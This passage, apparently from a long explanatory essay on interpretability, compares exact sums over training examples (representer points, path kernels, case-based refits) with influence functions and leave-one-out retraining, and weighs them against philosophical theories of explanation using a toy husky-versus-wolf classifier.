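If λ is zero, the formula for αᵢ divides by zero. The stationary condition then only requires the examples' gradients to sum to zero, which doesn't determine W. Part of W may also be left over from the random starting weights, in directions that no training example affects, and no sum over examples can account for that part.

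If the penalty is there but training stops early, some gradient g remains, and the correct equation is

W = Σᵢ αᵢ h(xᵢ) + g / 2λ

The toy classifier shows how much the last term can matter. After the single training step used earlier, its output for the husky on snow is +0.4. The representer formula gives −0.4, which is the opposite class, and omits the entire snow weight. Small penalties make the error worse because the formula divides by λ. At λ = 0.001, a value that Yeh and colleagues used, it multiplies the leftover gradient by 500.

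Wei and colleagues point out that a network's final parameters are often not a stationary point. Yeh and colleagues therefore refit the last layer with a more precise optimiser, keeping the features fixed. This problem is convex and quick to solve. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photos, the refit took about 7 seconds, and computing every training example's contribution to one prediction took another 0.1 seconds. A variant by Sui and colleagues (2021) avoids the refit by estimating how far the final parameters are from a true stationary point.

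For a network already trained, perhaps without a penalty, Yeh and colleagues fit the new last layer to the original network's outputs instead of the labels. The resulting sum is exact for the refitted network. Sarvmaili and colleagues therefore list representer points as explaining a "fine-tuned model", and several competing methods as explaining the original. Each weight now reflects the gap between the original and refitted networks' probabilities on that example, and a label matters only through its effect on the original network. Yeh and colleagues used this version for the animal photos, so their reading of the antelope labels requires an extra inference.

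They checked the refit on CIFAR-10 and found a correlation of almost 1 between the actual class probabilities and those from the sum. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because two independent models that are both nearly always right would also have an ordinary (Pearson) correlation close to 1. Engel, Wang and colleagues (2023) make this point in *Faithful and Efficient Explanations for Neural Networks*. Almost all the outputs of two such models are close to 0 or 1, and the same inputs get high or low outputs from both.

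### The layers below the last

Even a perfect representer sum takes h(x) as given. If the features of a deep classifier mix up snow and wolves, the sum shows which training photos have similar features, but it doesn't explain how the network learned those features or computes them. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) counts this dependence on the final representation as a disadvantage. Applying the theorem to a lower layer still leaves the layers beneath it unexplained, and *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (2020) adds that a stationary point is harder to compute for lower layers.

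Researchers disagree about how much is lost by looking only at the last layer. *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence* (2022) argues that different examples share so many features in that layer that their effects on the weights cancel, and recommends scores from the first layer. *First is Not Really Better Than Last* (2025) proves that including weights with high cancellation can improve the scores, so cancellation alone is a poor reason to choose one layer over another.

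In *Novel Kernel Models and Exact Representor Theory for Neural Networks*, Shilton, Rana and colleagues (2024) derive an exact formula that covers all layers of a finite feedforward network. The formula gives the change in the network's output from one step of gradient descent without a penalty, so it needs the parameters before and after that step. Its kernel depends on the step itself, and some of its terms belong to several training examples jointly.

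The one-parameter model f(x, w) = w²x from the previous section shows where joint terms come from. In its single training step, the point (1, 0) moved w by −0.1 and the point (2, 3) moved it by +0.2. For the query x = 1, the output changed by 2 × 0.1 + 0.1² = 0.21. Expanding 0.1² as (−0.1 + 0.2)² gives 0.01 for the first point, 0.04 for the second, and −0.04 for twice the product of their movements. The exact path kernel had no such joint term because it gave half of the −0.04 to each point. Shilton and colleagues' theory keeps joint terms separate, so it no longer has one term per example.

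### Kernel surrogates

Engel and colleagues train a kernel machine to behave like the network and measure how well it succeeds, rather than looking for an exact identity. Their main kernel is the gradient kernel at the final parameters, computed from every layer, summed over the classes, and scaled so that identical inputs have a similarity of 1. They then train a new weight for each training example and class, using the same data as the network. The training examples' contributions add up exactly to the kernel machine's score, but the kernel machine only approximates the network.

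They measure agreement with Kendall's τ, a rank correlation. For each pair of test inputs, the network and the surrogate either agree or disagree on which input gets the higher probability for its correct class. τ is the share of pairs on which they agree minus the share on which they disagree. Across eight combinations of network and dataset, τ ranged from 0.70 to 0.88, which means agreement on 85% to 94% of pairs. The two independent models in their thought experiment would reach a τ of about 0.5, or agreement on 75% of pairs.

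They also counted how often the network and the surrogate gave the same wrong answer, out of all the inputs that at least one of them got wrong. The table compares their main kernel with one that uses only last-layer features, as representer points do. ResNet18 is an image classifier, and BERT-base is a language model that they used to judge whether sentences are grammatical.

| Kernel | ResNet18: τ | ResNet18: shared errors | BERT-base: τ | BERT-base: shared errors |
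|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients from all layers | 0.78 | 75% | 0.81 | 67% |
| Last-layer features | 0.63 | 73% | 0.52 | 91% |

The main kernel is better as measured by τ, but for BERT-base the last-layer kernel reproduces more of the network's errors. We can't use a surrogate's contributions to explain a network's mistake that the surrogate doesn't reproduce, such as classifying the husky as a wolf. Both surrogates were within 0.3 percentage points of the networks' test accuracy, so we would have missed these differences by comparing accuracy alone.

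Agreement on ordinary inputs may not carry over to unusual ones. Engel and colleagues trained another network on images, a tenth of which had a yellow square and a false label. The last-layer surrogate's accuracy was 3.5 points below the network's on clean test images but 81 points below on images with the square.

### Past cases as reasons

In *Do Neural Networks Preserve Case Structure?*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) ask when a sum over training examples can count as reasoning from past cases. They take their standard from case-based decision theory, which Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed in 1995. In this theory, a decision-maker rates an action by adding up the returns it would have brought in past cases, each weighted by that case's relevance to the present situation. An irrelevant case has a weight of zero, and no weight can be negative.

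Yan and colleagues take the features from the last hidden layer of a trained network and fit a new linear model for each action by least squares. The targets are the returns rᵢ(a) of action a in each training case, not the network's own scores. The fitted score is then

Q(x, a) = Σᵢ cᵢ(x) rᵢ(a), with cᵢ(x) = h(xᵢ)ᵀ G⁻¹ h(x)

where G is the sum of h(xⱼ) h(xⱼ)ᵀ over all training cases. The coefficients cᵢ(x) depend on the query but are the same for every action. They combine the features of the training cases into exactly the features of the query. Many sets of coefficients can do that, and least squares picks the one with the smallest sum of squares. The experiments add a tiny penalty, which makes this property approximate but leaves the sum exact.

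The same method also works on the penalised toy classifier if we replace the returns with the targets +1 and −1. For the husky on snow, the contributions are +0.29 from wolf A, +0.47 from wolf B, −0.18 from husky C and −0.37 from husky D. They add up to 0.21, as the representer contributions did, but wolf A's representer contribution was −0.08. Both sums are exact for the same classifier and photo. Wolf A's two contributions differ because the representer method multiplies a similarity by the remaining error, while this method multiplies a different similarity by the target.

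For a real network, **the contributions add up exactly to the refitted score, not to the network's own score.** In one example from a bidding task, the network scored a low bid at 13.91 and a medium one at 7.35, a margin of 6.56. The refitted scores were 14.06 and 6.07, and the contributions add up to their margin of 7.99. Yan and colleagues prove that the two models must choose the same action whenever the refitted model's top action leads by more than twice the largest difference between the two models' scores for the same action. Across three tasks, this condition held for 80% to 96% of inputs, and the models chose the same action for 95% to 99%.

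The algebra makes the contributions add up for any features, so an exact sum is not evidence that the network learned anything. In a controlled test, Yan and colleagues generated the data with a case-based rule and refitted the scores on the features of an untrained network. The sum was just as exact, but the scores had a correlation of only 0.06 with the rule, compared with 0.996 on the trained network's features.

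Short lists of cases can also mislead. For the low bid, Yan and colleagues display three supporting and three opposing cases, whose contributions add up to −0.70. On these six alone, the network would have preferred the medium bid, but the other 13,426 cases contributed +8.70. Engel and colleagues also found that the bulk of the data, rather than any small group of cases, determined their surrogates' output. When Yan and colleagues removed the ten most supportive cases and refitted, the margin fell by about 0.2% on average, which they could not distinguish from the effect of removing ten cases at random.

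The coefficients can serve as relevance weights only if none of them is negative. A case with a negative coefficient counts against an action because the action did well in that case, which makes no sense if the coefficient measures relevance. Yan and colleagues checked this condition on 250 inputs from the bidding task, which combines real data on electricity demand with returns from an invented market price. The sum was valid for every input, but every input also had at least one negative coefficient. About 44% of all the coefficients were negative.

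Failing the condition shows that the coefficients least squares picks aren't relevance weights, but not that the network's decisions are incompatible with case-based reasoning. Without a penalty, the toy coefficients for a husky without snow, (0, −1), are −1/11 for wolf A, 1/11 for wolf B, 2/11 for husky C and 4/11 for husky D. One is negative, so the condition fails. But the non-negative coefficients 0, 0, 1/11 and 5/11 also reproduce the photo's features and give the same score, −6/11. In the controlled test, every query had negative coefficients, although a rule with only non-negative weights had generated the data.

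A sum can be valid without its terms having a meaningful interpretation, and agreement on decisions does not settle whether they have one. Yan and colleagues built a separate, explicitly case-based model for the bidding task, which rates each bid by its returns in the 50 most similar training cases. It chose the same bid as the network on 95.9% of inputs, but for the high bid, the correlation between the network's score and the case-based model's support was only 0.112. Comparing only the chosen bids would not have revealed how differently the two models rated the high bid.

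## Whether an exact formula is enough to explain

Exactness is the main attraction of these sums as explanations. Written out, the argument for them has three premises:

1. The sum equals the output.
2. Each term refers to a training example, which anyone can inspect.
3. Whatever derives an outcome from parts that people can inspect explains that outcome.

Whether the sum equals the trained network's output depends on the method. The exact path kernel decomposes the output of the actual network, Domingos's sum decomposes the output of an idealised network, and representer points often decompose the output of a refitted one. Even a perfect match shows only that the terms contain enough information to determine the output. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) raise this problem for a different tool, which turns a network's internal state into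 an English description and then rebuilds the state from the description alone. They argue that a successful rebuild shows that the description identifies the state, but not that it correctly describes what the state does.

Readers can inspect the training examples, but usually not the rest of each term. In the toy model, anyone can check that wolf B's similarity to the husky on snow is 4, because the snow contributes 2 × 2 and the face contributes 0. In a network with 100,000 parameters, one similarity is a sum of 100,000 products, and it changes at every training step. Someone who reads the table learns which photo contributed and how much, but has to guess which features of the photo mattered.

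### Explanation as derivation

The idea that deriving an outcome explains it has a long history. Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, proposed that explaining an event means deducing it from general laws and the particular conditions that held before or during the event. The deduction must be valid and depend on the laws, and the premises must be testable and true. In one of their examples, someone plunges a mercury thermometer into hot water, and the mercury drops briefly before it rises. The glass warms and expands first, leaving more room for the mercury. Then the heat reaches the mercury, which expands more than the glass. The laws of expansion and conduction, together with the facts about the thermometer, imply both the drop and the rise.

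Training fits this pattern quite well. The particular conditions are the starting parameters, the labelled photos, the order of the batches and the learning rate. The update rule serves as the law, and the output on the husky follows. The rule is more than a coincidence, though it isn't a law of nature, because a programmer chose it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* discusses Hempel's example of a coincidence, which is that all members of a certain school board in 1964 are bald. Even if true, this can't explain why any one member is bald. The update rule, by contrast, would have applied to other photos too.

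Hempel and Oppenheim also hold that an explanation is fully adequate only if someone who knew its premises in time could have used them to predict the event. The training recipe meets this condition, since anyone can run it and see what the network answers. The table of contributions is much less useful for prediction, because filling it in requires following the parameters to the end of training, and by then one could show the network the photo and see its answer.

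Some derivations are worse, because nobody can check their premises without checking the conclusion. Hempel and Oppenheim show how to derive that Mount Everest is snow-capped from the law that all metals conduct heat well. They add the premise that if this law holds for the Eiffel Tower, then Everest is snow-capped. Anyone who accepts the law has to look at Everest to find out whether the added premise is true. The exact path kernel doesn't have this fault, because one can compute every contribution from the saved parameters before comparing the total with the network's output, as Bell and colleagues did.

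Hempel and Oppenheim deny that similarity explains anything by itself. The logician W. S. Jevons had held that one can explain shooting stars by showing that they are pieces of a comet. Hempel and Oppenheim reply that this explains nothing without the laws by which friction produces heat and light. By the same reasoning, a husky's resemblance to two wolves in the training data explains the network's answer only together with a rule for how resemblance affects the output. Unlike a gallery of similar-looking photos, the kernel formulas supply such a rule.

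### Flagpoles and birth-control pills

Philosophers soon found derivations that meet these requirements but explain nothing. Given the sun's angle and the laws of light, one can derive the length of a flagpole's shadow from the pole's height, or the height from the shadow. Both deductions are valid, but the shadow doesn't explain the height. The usual reason given is that the pole causes the shadow and not the other way round.

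A sum over training examples is an equation, which doesn't by itself determine which terms explain the others. From the husky's score of 0.4 and the contributions of the other three photos, one can calculate that wolf B contributed +0.4, but the score doesn't explain wolf B's contribution. For path-based sums, the order of events in training provides the direction of explanation. A photo enters a batch, its gradient moves the parameters, and this changes the network's output for the husky.

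The representer point formula derives a network's last-layer weights from a coefficient αᵢ for each training example. Each αᵢ comes from the slope of the loss at the end of training, and that slope depends on the finished last-layer weights. This is close to calculating a flagpole's height from its shadow, which gives the right height but doesn't explain why the pole is that tall.

Irrelevant premises are a problem for both kinds of sum. In an example by the philosopher Wesley Salmon, no man who regularly takes birth-control pills becomes pregnant, John Jones is a man who regularly takes them, and therefore he does not become pregnant. The argument is sound, but the pills have nothing to do with the outcome. Salmon concluded that irrelevancies are "harmless in arguments but fatal in explanations" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

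A small change to the toy model shows how this can happen in a sum over examples. Suppose someone adds two identical photos of an animal on snow, each with the numbers (2, −2), and labels one "wolf" and the other "husky". Their effects on the weights cancel in the first training step, so the weights end up the same as they would have been without the pair. But the misjudged husky has a similarity of 6 to each photo, so their contributions are +0.6 and −0.6, the largest in the table, while the total is still exactly 0.4. A defender of the sum can reply that each photo did affect the weights, and that removing only one of them would have changed the output. Philosophers who tie explanation to the effects of interventions would start from that change in output instead of the contributions in the table.

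Even when an example is relevant, only some of its properties may be. Salmon later proposed that explaining an event means tracing the physical processes that led to it. Christopher Hitchcock objected that a billiard ball carries both momentum and a smudge of chalk into a collision, and tracing the ball doesn't reveal which of them determines where the balls go next. A contribution has the same weakness, because it traces a photo and leaves open what in the photo mattered. The original toy model is simple enough for a finer breakdown:

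| Training photo | From snow | From face | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf A | +0.4 | −0.1 | +0.3 |
| Wolf B | +0.4 | 0 | +0.4 |
| Husky C | 0 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Husky D | 0 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Total | +0.8 | −0.4 | +0.4 |

This grid does explain the mistake, since it shows that both wolves helped only through their snow. In a deep network, each entry of a gradient corresponds to a parameter, so the same breakdown would have one column per parameter, and most would mean nothing to a reader.

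### An identity that holds for every network

Another objection is that the sum is trivial because every smooth model trained by gradient descent has one, so its existence can't explain why a particular network gave a particular answer. Large networks can fit randomly assigned labels, and the outputs of a network that has done so decompose just as exactly as those of a useful one.

The toy model illustrates the objection. If we swap the labels of wolf B and husky C and take the same single training step, the snow weight becomes 0 and the face weight becomes 0.2, so the husky on snow scores −0.2 and the classifier correctly answers "husky". The contributions are +0.3, −0.4, +0.1 and −0.2. They add up exactly to the score, as they do for the classifier trained with correct labels, but only the one trained with two wrong labels classifies this photo correctly.

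The same example also suggests a reply, because the numbers differ between the two cases even though the identity is the same. The change in wolf B's contribution from +0.4 to −0.4 accounts for most of the difference between the two answers. Similarly, a bank balance always equals the opening balance plus deposits minus withdrawals. That equation can't explain why a particular customer has no money, but the entries on the statement might. The contributions in a path-based sum are like those entries, in that they record changes that training actually made.

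The comparison with a bank statement is limited because a photo's contribution depends on all the earlier training steps, and therefore on what the network had already learned from other photos, while the size of a rent payment doesn't depend on the other entries. But the reply does answer the charge of triviality. The theorem alone doesn't explain any particular prediction, so any explanation has to come from the numbers.

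Some theories of explanation count generality as a merit. *Explanatory Unification* (Kitcher, 1981) developed the view that science explains by unifying, that is, by deriving many different phenomena from a few patterns of argument. Newton's mechanics is a standard example, because it covers both the planets and objects falling on Earth. A single formula for every output of every smooth network might seem to do very well by this standard.

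Kitcher also requires the patterns to be stringent, so that they can't be used to derive almost anything. The kernel machine form alone, with weights that vary freely with the query, fails this requirement because it can fit almost any function. The formulas that compute the contributions from a recorded training run are far stricter, since they allow only one value for each contribution.

Stringency may not be enough for explanation. Gijsbers (2011), in *Explanation and determination*, points out that Kitcher's theory has trouble excluding arguments that derive a fact from itself. To exclude them, Kitcher rejected any pattern that could yield every possible sentence once the rules for filling it in were loosened. Gijsbers's counterexample is the pattern "X is bigger than the moon, therefore X is bigger than the moon". It explains nothing, but it passes the test because it yields only sentences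 about things bigger than the moon, however loose the rules. "The network's output is 0.4, therefore the network's output is 0.4" would pass too, so this version of unification doesn't distinguish explaining an output from restating it.

Gijsbers finds a rival theory by Gerhard Schurz and Karel Lambert more promising on this point. In their theory, unification increases as more facts are derived from fewer basic ones, so deriving a fact from itself adds nothing. Sums over training examples do badly by this measure. With 10,000 training images, deriving the output for each photo takes 10,000 new contributions. A list of weights does better, because the same 100,000 weights give the output for every photo. The training recipe probably does best, since the code, the data and a random seed together produce the weights and everything that follows from them.

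Unification also has trouble with the flagpole example. Barnes (1992), in *Explanatory Unification and the Problem of Asymmetry*, argues that it can't account for the direction of explanation. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents the problem, Newton's laws let us derive the planets' future positions from their present ones, or their present positions from their future ones, using the same pattern of derivation. We can likewise run the gradient flow equation backwards, from the final parameters and the training data, to recover the random starting parameters. This backward derivation is as general as the forward one, but a trained classifier doesn't explain the random numbers it started from.

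### Other exact rewritings

A network's list of weights is an exact formula for its output. It holds for every input, and anyone can inspect the individual numbers. If deriving an outcome from inspectable parts were enough to explain it, printing out all the parameters of a large network would explain everything it does. Hardly anyone accepts that, so an explanation must require something more. A defender of the sums can say that the parts must also mean something to people, as photos do and parameters usually don't.

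Input features often mean something to people too, and many networks have an exact formula in terms of them. A ReLU unit passes on a positive input unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. For any particular photo, each unit is therefore either on or off, and as long as none of them switches, the whole network is a linear function. Take an invented network with two such units, where s is the snow score and p is the face score:

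f = ReLU(s + p) − ½ ReLU(−p)

For the husky on snow, s is 2 and p is −1. Both units are on, and the output is 1 − ½ = 0.5, or "wolf". While both stay on, the network's output is exactly s + 1.5p, so the snow contributes +2 and the face −1.5. Without any snow, the output would be −0.5, but this formula gives −1.5. The formula fails because the first unit switches off when the snow score falls to 1, and removing the rest of the snow has no further effect.

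A decision tree can include all the linear formulas at once. It asks a series of yes-or-no questions about which units are on and ends with the right formula for each combination of answers. Since a snow score can't be negative, the invented network needs only two questions:

- If p is at least 0, the output is s + p.
- If p is negative and s + p is positive, the output is s + 1.5p.
- If p is negative and s + p is zero or less, the output is 0.5p.

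Most people would find this tree easier to read than the original formula. In a deeper network, the answers to earlier questions turn each later question into a linear test on the input, so the tree remains exact. But a network with n hidden units can need up to 2ⁿ endings. For 100 units, that is about 10³⁰, and nobody could read the tree even if only a tiny share of those endings occurred.

Decision trees can also be rewritten exactly. Mahler (2026), in *Kernel of Partition Paths*, cites a proof that a standard decision tree makes the same predictions as a linear model whose features come from the tree's splits. Mahler then fits a new linear model with one feature for each node in a forest of trees, and divides its predictions exactly among the splits. Mahler calls the result an "exact algebraic accounting" and acknowledges that dividing the credit among the input variables means choosing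 one of many possible divisions.

| Exact rewriting | Parts | Where it holds | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of weights | Parameters | Every input | One number per parameter |
| Locally linear form | Input features | Inputs that switch on the same units | One coefficient per feature, plus a constant |
| Decision tree | Questions and linear formulas | Every input | Up to 2ⁿ endings for n hidden units |
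| Path-based sum | Training examples | One input at a time | One contribution per example, plus the starting output |

The first three rewritings describe the finished function, so they would be the same however the network got its weights. A path-based sum adds information about training, which makes it harder to dismiss as a mere restatement. This does not settle which rewriting is the best explanation. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) recommend judging decompositions by how well they support causal understanding, prediction and intervention. An exact formula can be of little use for any of these.

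### Sums that nobody can read

If the parts have to mean something to people, the number of parts matters too. Suppose a network was trained on a million photos, and each contributes either +0.001 or −0.001 to an output. If 500,500 contributions are positive and 499,500 are negative, the output is +1. Each photo is easy to look at, but none has a larger effect than any other. A person who added one contribution per second would need more than 11 days to check the total, and would probably learn nothing about the prediction.

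The machine-learning researcher Zachary Lipton calls a model simulatable if a person can work through every step of its calculation from the input and parameters in a reasonable time. The toy classifier is simulatable whether it is written as two weights or as a sum over four photos. Lipton points out that a linear model with a huge number of features or a very deep decision tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network. Size matters for kernel machines too, since a person can work through a sum over four stored photos but not over a million.

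One response is to rank the contributions and show only the largest. This works if a few examples dominate, but often they don't. In Yan and colleagues' bidding example, the cases left off the short list reversed the result. If a million contributions are all the same size, they can't be ranked by size.

Grouping the examples works better, because it keeps the sum exact while making it as short as one likes. In the toy model, the photos with snow contribute +0.7 and those without snow contribute −0.3. The total is still 0.4, and the grouping points to the problem. But a person chose to group by snow. Grouping the photos by file size would give an equally exact and short sum, and the decomposition provides no reason to prefer one grouping over the other.

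A more radical response is to separate explanation from understanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that traditional theories are about what makes an explanation correct, which is different from whether a particular audience can follow it. General relativity explains why the sun deflects starlight, although most people can't follow the equations. A sum with a million terms might likewise be a correct explanation that no human can understand. This position is consistent, but it gives up much of the sums' appeal. Domingos presented his theorem as a way to make deep networks less opaque, and an explanation that nobody can understand leaves them as opaque as before.

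Scientists often explain things with models they know to be slightly false. The ideal gas law treats molecules as points that don't attract one another, and it still explains why the pressure rises when someone heats a sealed container. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a gas could have reached the same final pressure through a vast number of other molecular paths, a fact that an exact record of the actual paths leaves out.

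Similarly, the classifier would probably still have predicted "wolf" if it had been trained with different photos, batches and starting weights, provided that the wolves stood on snow and the huskies didn't. A sentence about the snow is less precise than a table of contributions, but it gives more information about what the mistake depended on.

Idealisation does harm when it removes what needs explaining. Zhao (2026) says in *From Approximation to Emergence* that a theorem about "lazy" training, in which the kernel stays nearly fixed, may explain why very wide networks converge but not how networks learn features.

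If small errors can be harmless, then exactness isn't what makes a sum explanatory. In the one-parameter example, the first-order figure of 0.20 explains the change in the output about as well as the exact 0.21. But exactness does guarantee that nothing important is left out of the sum. This matters because people most often want explanations for unusual outputs, where approximations are least reliable. For example, Engel and colleagues' surrogates failed to reproduce some of their networks' mistakes.

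### Competing with random sampling

The Alignment Research Center, which works on AI alignment theory, has proposed a test of understanding that doesn't depend on human understanding. In *Competing with sampling*, Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues (2025) want to estimate a network's average output over a range of inputs, such as how often it would do something catastrophic. The obvious method is to average the network's outputs on randomly chosen inputs. The test is whether an algorithm that has an explanation of the network's structure can produce an estimate at least as accurate with the same amount of computation.

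In their example, a catastrophe happens only if three independent conditions all hold, and each holds for one input in a million. The probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸, so estimating it by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ random inputs. Someone who knows about the three conditions can estimate the probability of each separately, with about three million inputs in total, and multiply the results.

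Such an explanation may be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people. Neyman and colleagues contrast this full, algorithmic understanding with the partial, human understanding that most interpretability research aims for. The test also has to rule out an "explanation" that just contains the right average, a form of cheating that resembles Gijsbers's problem. The formal version therefore requires estimates in many randomly chosen contexts, where storing a single answer doesn't help.

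The test gives a score, not just a pass or fail. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* describes plotting an estimate's squared error against the computation it needs. If a model has to choose among ten numbers, one can guess without any analysis that it will be right 10% of the time, which counts as a very crude estimate from structure.

So far the results are mixed. *Low probability estimation* reports experiments on rare outputs of small language models with one to four layers. Methods that used the models' internals beat plain random sampling, but did worse than more sophisticated sampling methods that treated the models as black boxes. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* presents a clearer success with simple, untrained networks with random weights. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the best algorithms beat sampling over a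 wide range of computing budgets without running the network, and sometimes matched sampling's accuracy with less than a hundredth of the computation. Extending this to trained networks is still an open problem.

The exact path kernel would do very badly on this test. Its sum equals the network's output for each input, so averaging the sums over a random sample gives the same estimate as averaging the outputs, with the same error, but takes far more computation. With 1,000 training steps and 200 points along each step, one sum requires 200,000 gradients for the query alone, while the output requires a single run of the network.

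The average output of a kernel machine with a simple, fixed kernel can be computed without sampling. The toy classifier is linear, so its average output is its output for the average photo. If new photos have an average snow score of 1 and an average face score of 0, the average output is 0.4. For some other kernels, a formula gives the average similarity between a stored example and a random input. The path kernel of a deep network has no such formula, because it depends on gradients from throughout training.

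A defender of the path-based sums can object that the test measures the wrong thing. The sums describe how training led to one particular output, but the test favors methods that predict, with little computation, how a finished network behaves over many inputs. Predicting something accurately with little computation also isn't the same as explaining it. We can work out a flagpole's height by measuring its shadow, but the shadow doesn't explain why the pole is that tall.

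## Contribution to a prediction versus the effect of removing an example

The philosopher James Woodward argues in *Making Things Happen* (2003) that explaining an outcome means saying how it would have differed if something else had been different. On this interventionist view, the difference must come from an intervention, which changes one factor and affects the outcome only through that factor. Sawing a metre off a flagpole shortens its shadow, but shining a second lamp on the shadow doesn't change the pole, so the pole's height can explain the shadow's length but not the reverse. By the same test, the birth-control pills don't explain why John Jones doesn't become pregnant, because he still wouldn't if he stopped taking them.

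The obvious way to intervene on a training example is to leave it out and train again. The resulting change in the output is the example's counterfactual effect. In the toy classifier, wolf B's counterfactual effect matched its contribution after the first training step but not after later ones, because removing wolf B also changed what the other photos contributed.

### Leave-one-out retraining

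Write f(x; D) for a network's output on the query x after training on the dataset D. The leave-one-out effect of an example z is

f(x; D without z) − f(x; D)

A negative value means that the output falls when z is missing.

As Biderman and colleagues noted, one can measure the effect of removing an example for one particular network, keeping the starting weights and batch order the same, or average it over many training runs. The average can miss large changes. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, identified training examples that drastically change the distribution of a measurement over training runs without necessarily changing its mean.

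### Two models where the numbers disagree

Two tiny models are enough to prove that an example's contribution to a prediction can differ from the effect of removing that example. Both start with zero weights and train by gradient flow until the weights stop changing. The loss is half the sum of the squared errors.

The first model is f(x) = wx, and its training set contains two copies of the point x = 1 with target 1. The query is also x = 1. The two copies have the same error at every moment and the same gradient kernel with the query, so their contributions are equal. Training ends at w = 1, where the output is 1, so each copy has contributed ½. If we remove either copy, the other still brings w to 1, only more slowly, so the final output doesn't change.

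The gap between a copy's contribution and the effect of removing it grows during training. At time t, the output is 1 − e⁻²ᵗ with both copies and 1 − e⁻ᵗ with one. At t = 0.1, each copy has contributed 0.091, and removing one would have lowered the output by 0.086. At t = 3, each has contributed 0.499, but removing one would have lowered the output by 0.047.

The second model is f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Its training examples are A = (1, 1) and B = (0, 1), both with target 1, and the query is (1, 0). For a linear model, the gradient kernel is the inner product of the inputs. It is 1 for A and the query and 0 for B and the query, so B's contribution is zero throughout training.

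With both examples, the only weights that fit the data are w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 1, so the output on the query is 0. Without B, any weights that add up to 1 fit the data. Training on A alone raises both weights equally from zero until w₁ = w₂ = ½, which gives an output of ½. Removing B therefore changes the output from 0 to ½, even though B has no contribution.

B has this effect by changing A's error. At first A pushes w₁ up, to a maximum of about 0.27. Meanwhile both examples push w₂ up, until the model's output on A exceeds its target. A then pushes w₁ back down to zero, which cancels its earlier contribution. Without B, the output on A never exceeds the target, and A's contribution ends at ½. The table of contributions for the full dataset contains two zeros and shows none of these changes.

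### Influence functions

Leave-one-out retraining for each of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images would take 50,000 training runs. Influence functions instead estimate the effect of removing each image from the trained model's data, without retraining. They come from robust statistics in the 1970s, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang introduced them to deep learning in 2017.

Suppose that the loss is an average over N examples and that the parameters w minimise it. Removing z shifts the minimum slightly. The influence function assumes that this shift is proportional to the weight taken off z, which gives

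change in f(x) ≈ (1/N) ∇f(x, w) · H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, w)

Here ∇ℓ(z, w) is the gradient of the loss on z, and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how the average loss curves in every direction. The inverse of H converts the gradient that z no longer contributes into a change in the parameters. The same gradient produces a larger change in directions where the loss curves less.

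The penalised husky classifier meets the formula's conditions. Its output on the husky on snow is +0.21, and wolf B's representer contribution is +0.74. According to the influence function, removing wolf B lowers the output by 0.17, to about 0.04. Actual retraining lowers it by 0.30, to −0.09, and the answer changes to "husky". The estimate falls short because the formula extrapolates from a tiny change, and removing one of four photos is a large change. The formula is usually more accurate when each example is a small part of the data.

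The derivation requires a strongly convex loss, which curves upwards in every direction and so has a single minimum. It also requires that training has reached that minimum. Neural networks generally violate both conditions. H may then have no inverse, so people add a damping term to make it invertible.

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, divided the discrepancy with retraining into five parts. Two are ordinary approximation errors, from assuming a straight-line response and from solving the equations inexactly. For most of the networks they tested, these were at least ten times smaller than the discrepancy that came from the other three parts:

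- The formula corresponds to continuing from the finished network, not to starting again from the initial weights.
- The damping term keeps the parameters close to their present values.
- Networks usually stop training before they reach a minimum, so retraining also includes changes that have nothing to do with the missing example.

In the model with A and B, the effect of removing B depends on where training starts. The trained weights, (0, 1), already fit A, so continuing training from there without B changes nothing, while starting again from zero gives ½. As Bae and colleagues note, gradient descent on a quadratic loss ends at the solution closest to where it started.

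They conclude that influence functions accurately approximate how a trained network changes when its fit to one example gets worse while its parameters and other predictions stay close to what they were. This can help find mislabelled examples, but it doesn't show what the network would have predicted if it had never seen the example. Mlodozeniec and colleagues later derived influence functions without assuming convexity, which helps explain why they work as well as they do. However, a 2026 paper on language models, *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, cites several studies in which the estimates correspond only weakly to the effects of real interventions.

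### Differentiating through the whole training run

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) uses a broader framework called datamodeling. A datamodel is a function that predicts a trained model's output directly from the choice of training data. It is usually linear, with one coefficient for each training example. Some researchers fit the coefficients by training many models on random subsets of the data and recording their outputs.

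MAGIC needs only one training run to estimate the effect of removing examples. It gives each training example a weight, which is 1 if the example is in the dataset and 0 if it is missing. These weights affect the final output through every training step. MAGIC works backwards through the saved steps with the chain rule to find the exact slope of the output with respect to each weight. To predict the effect of removing a set of examples, it adds up their slopes and reverses the sign. This is also a sum over training examples, but it estimates a change in the output rather than reproducing the output.

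The standard test is the linear datamodeling score. Researchers remove a random part of the training set, retrain, and repeat this many times. The score is the rank correlation between the outputs a method predicts and the outputs of the retrained models, so 1 means the two rankings match exactly. With 1% of CIFAR-10 removed, MAGIC scored 0.96 and earlier methods scored 0.25. On a language model with two billion parameters, MAGIC scored 0.97 and the earlier methods did no better than guessing.

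Each query requires its own pass back through training, at three to five times the cost of training the model. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, spread a limited number of passes over many queries. Their results for 500 queries, with 1% of the data removed, show what the savings cost in accuracy:

| Passes through training | Image classifier (CIFAR-10) | Small language model |
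|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| 100 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 500 (exact slopes) | 0.91 | 0.995 |

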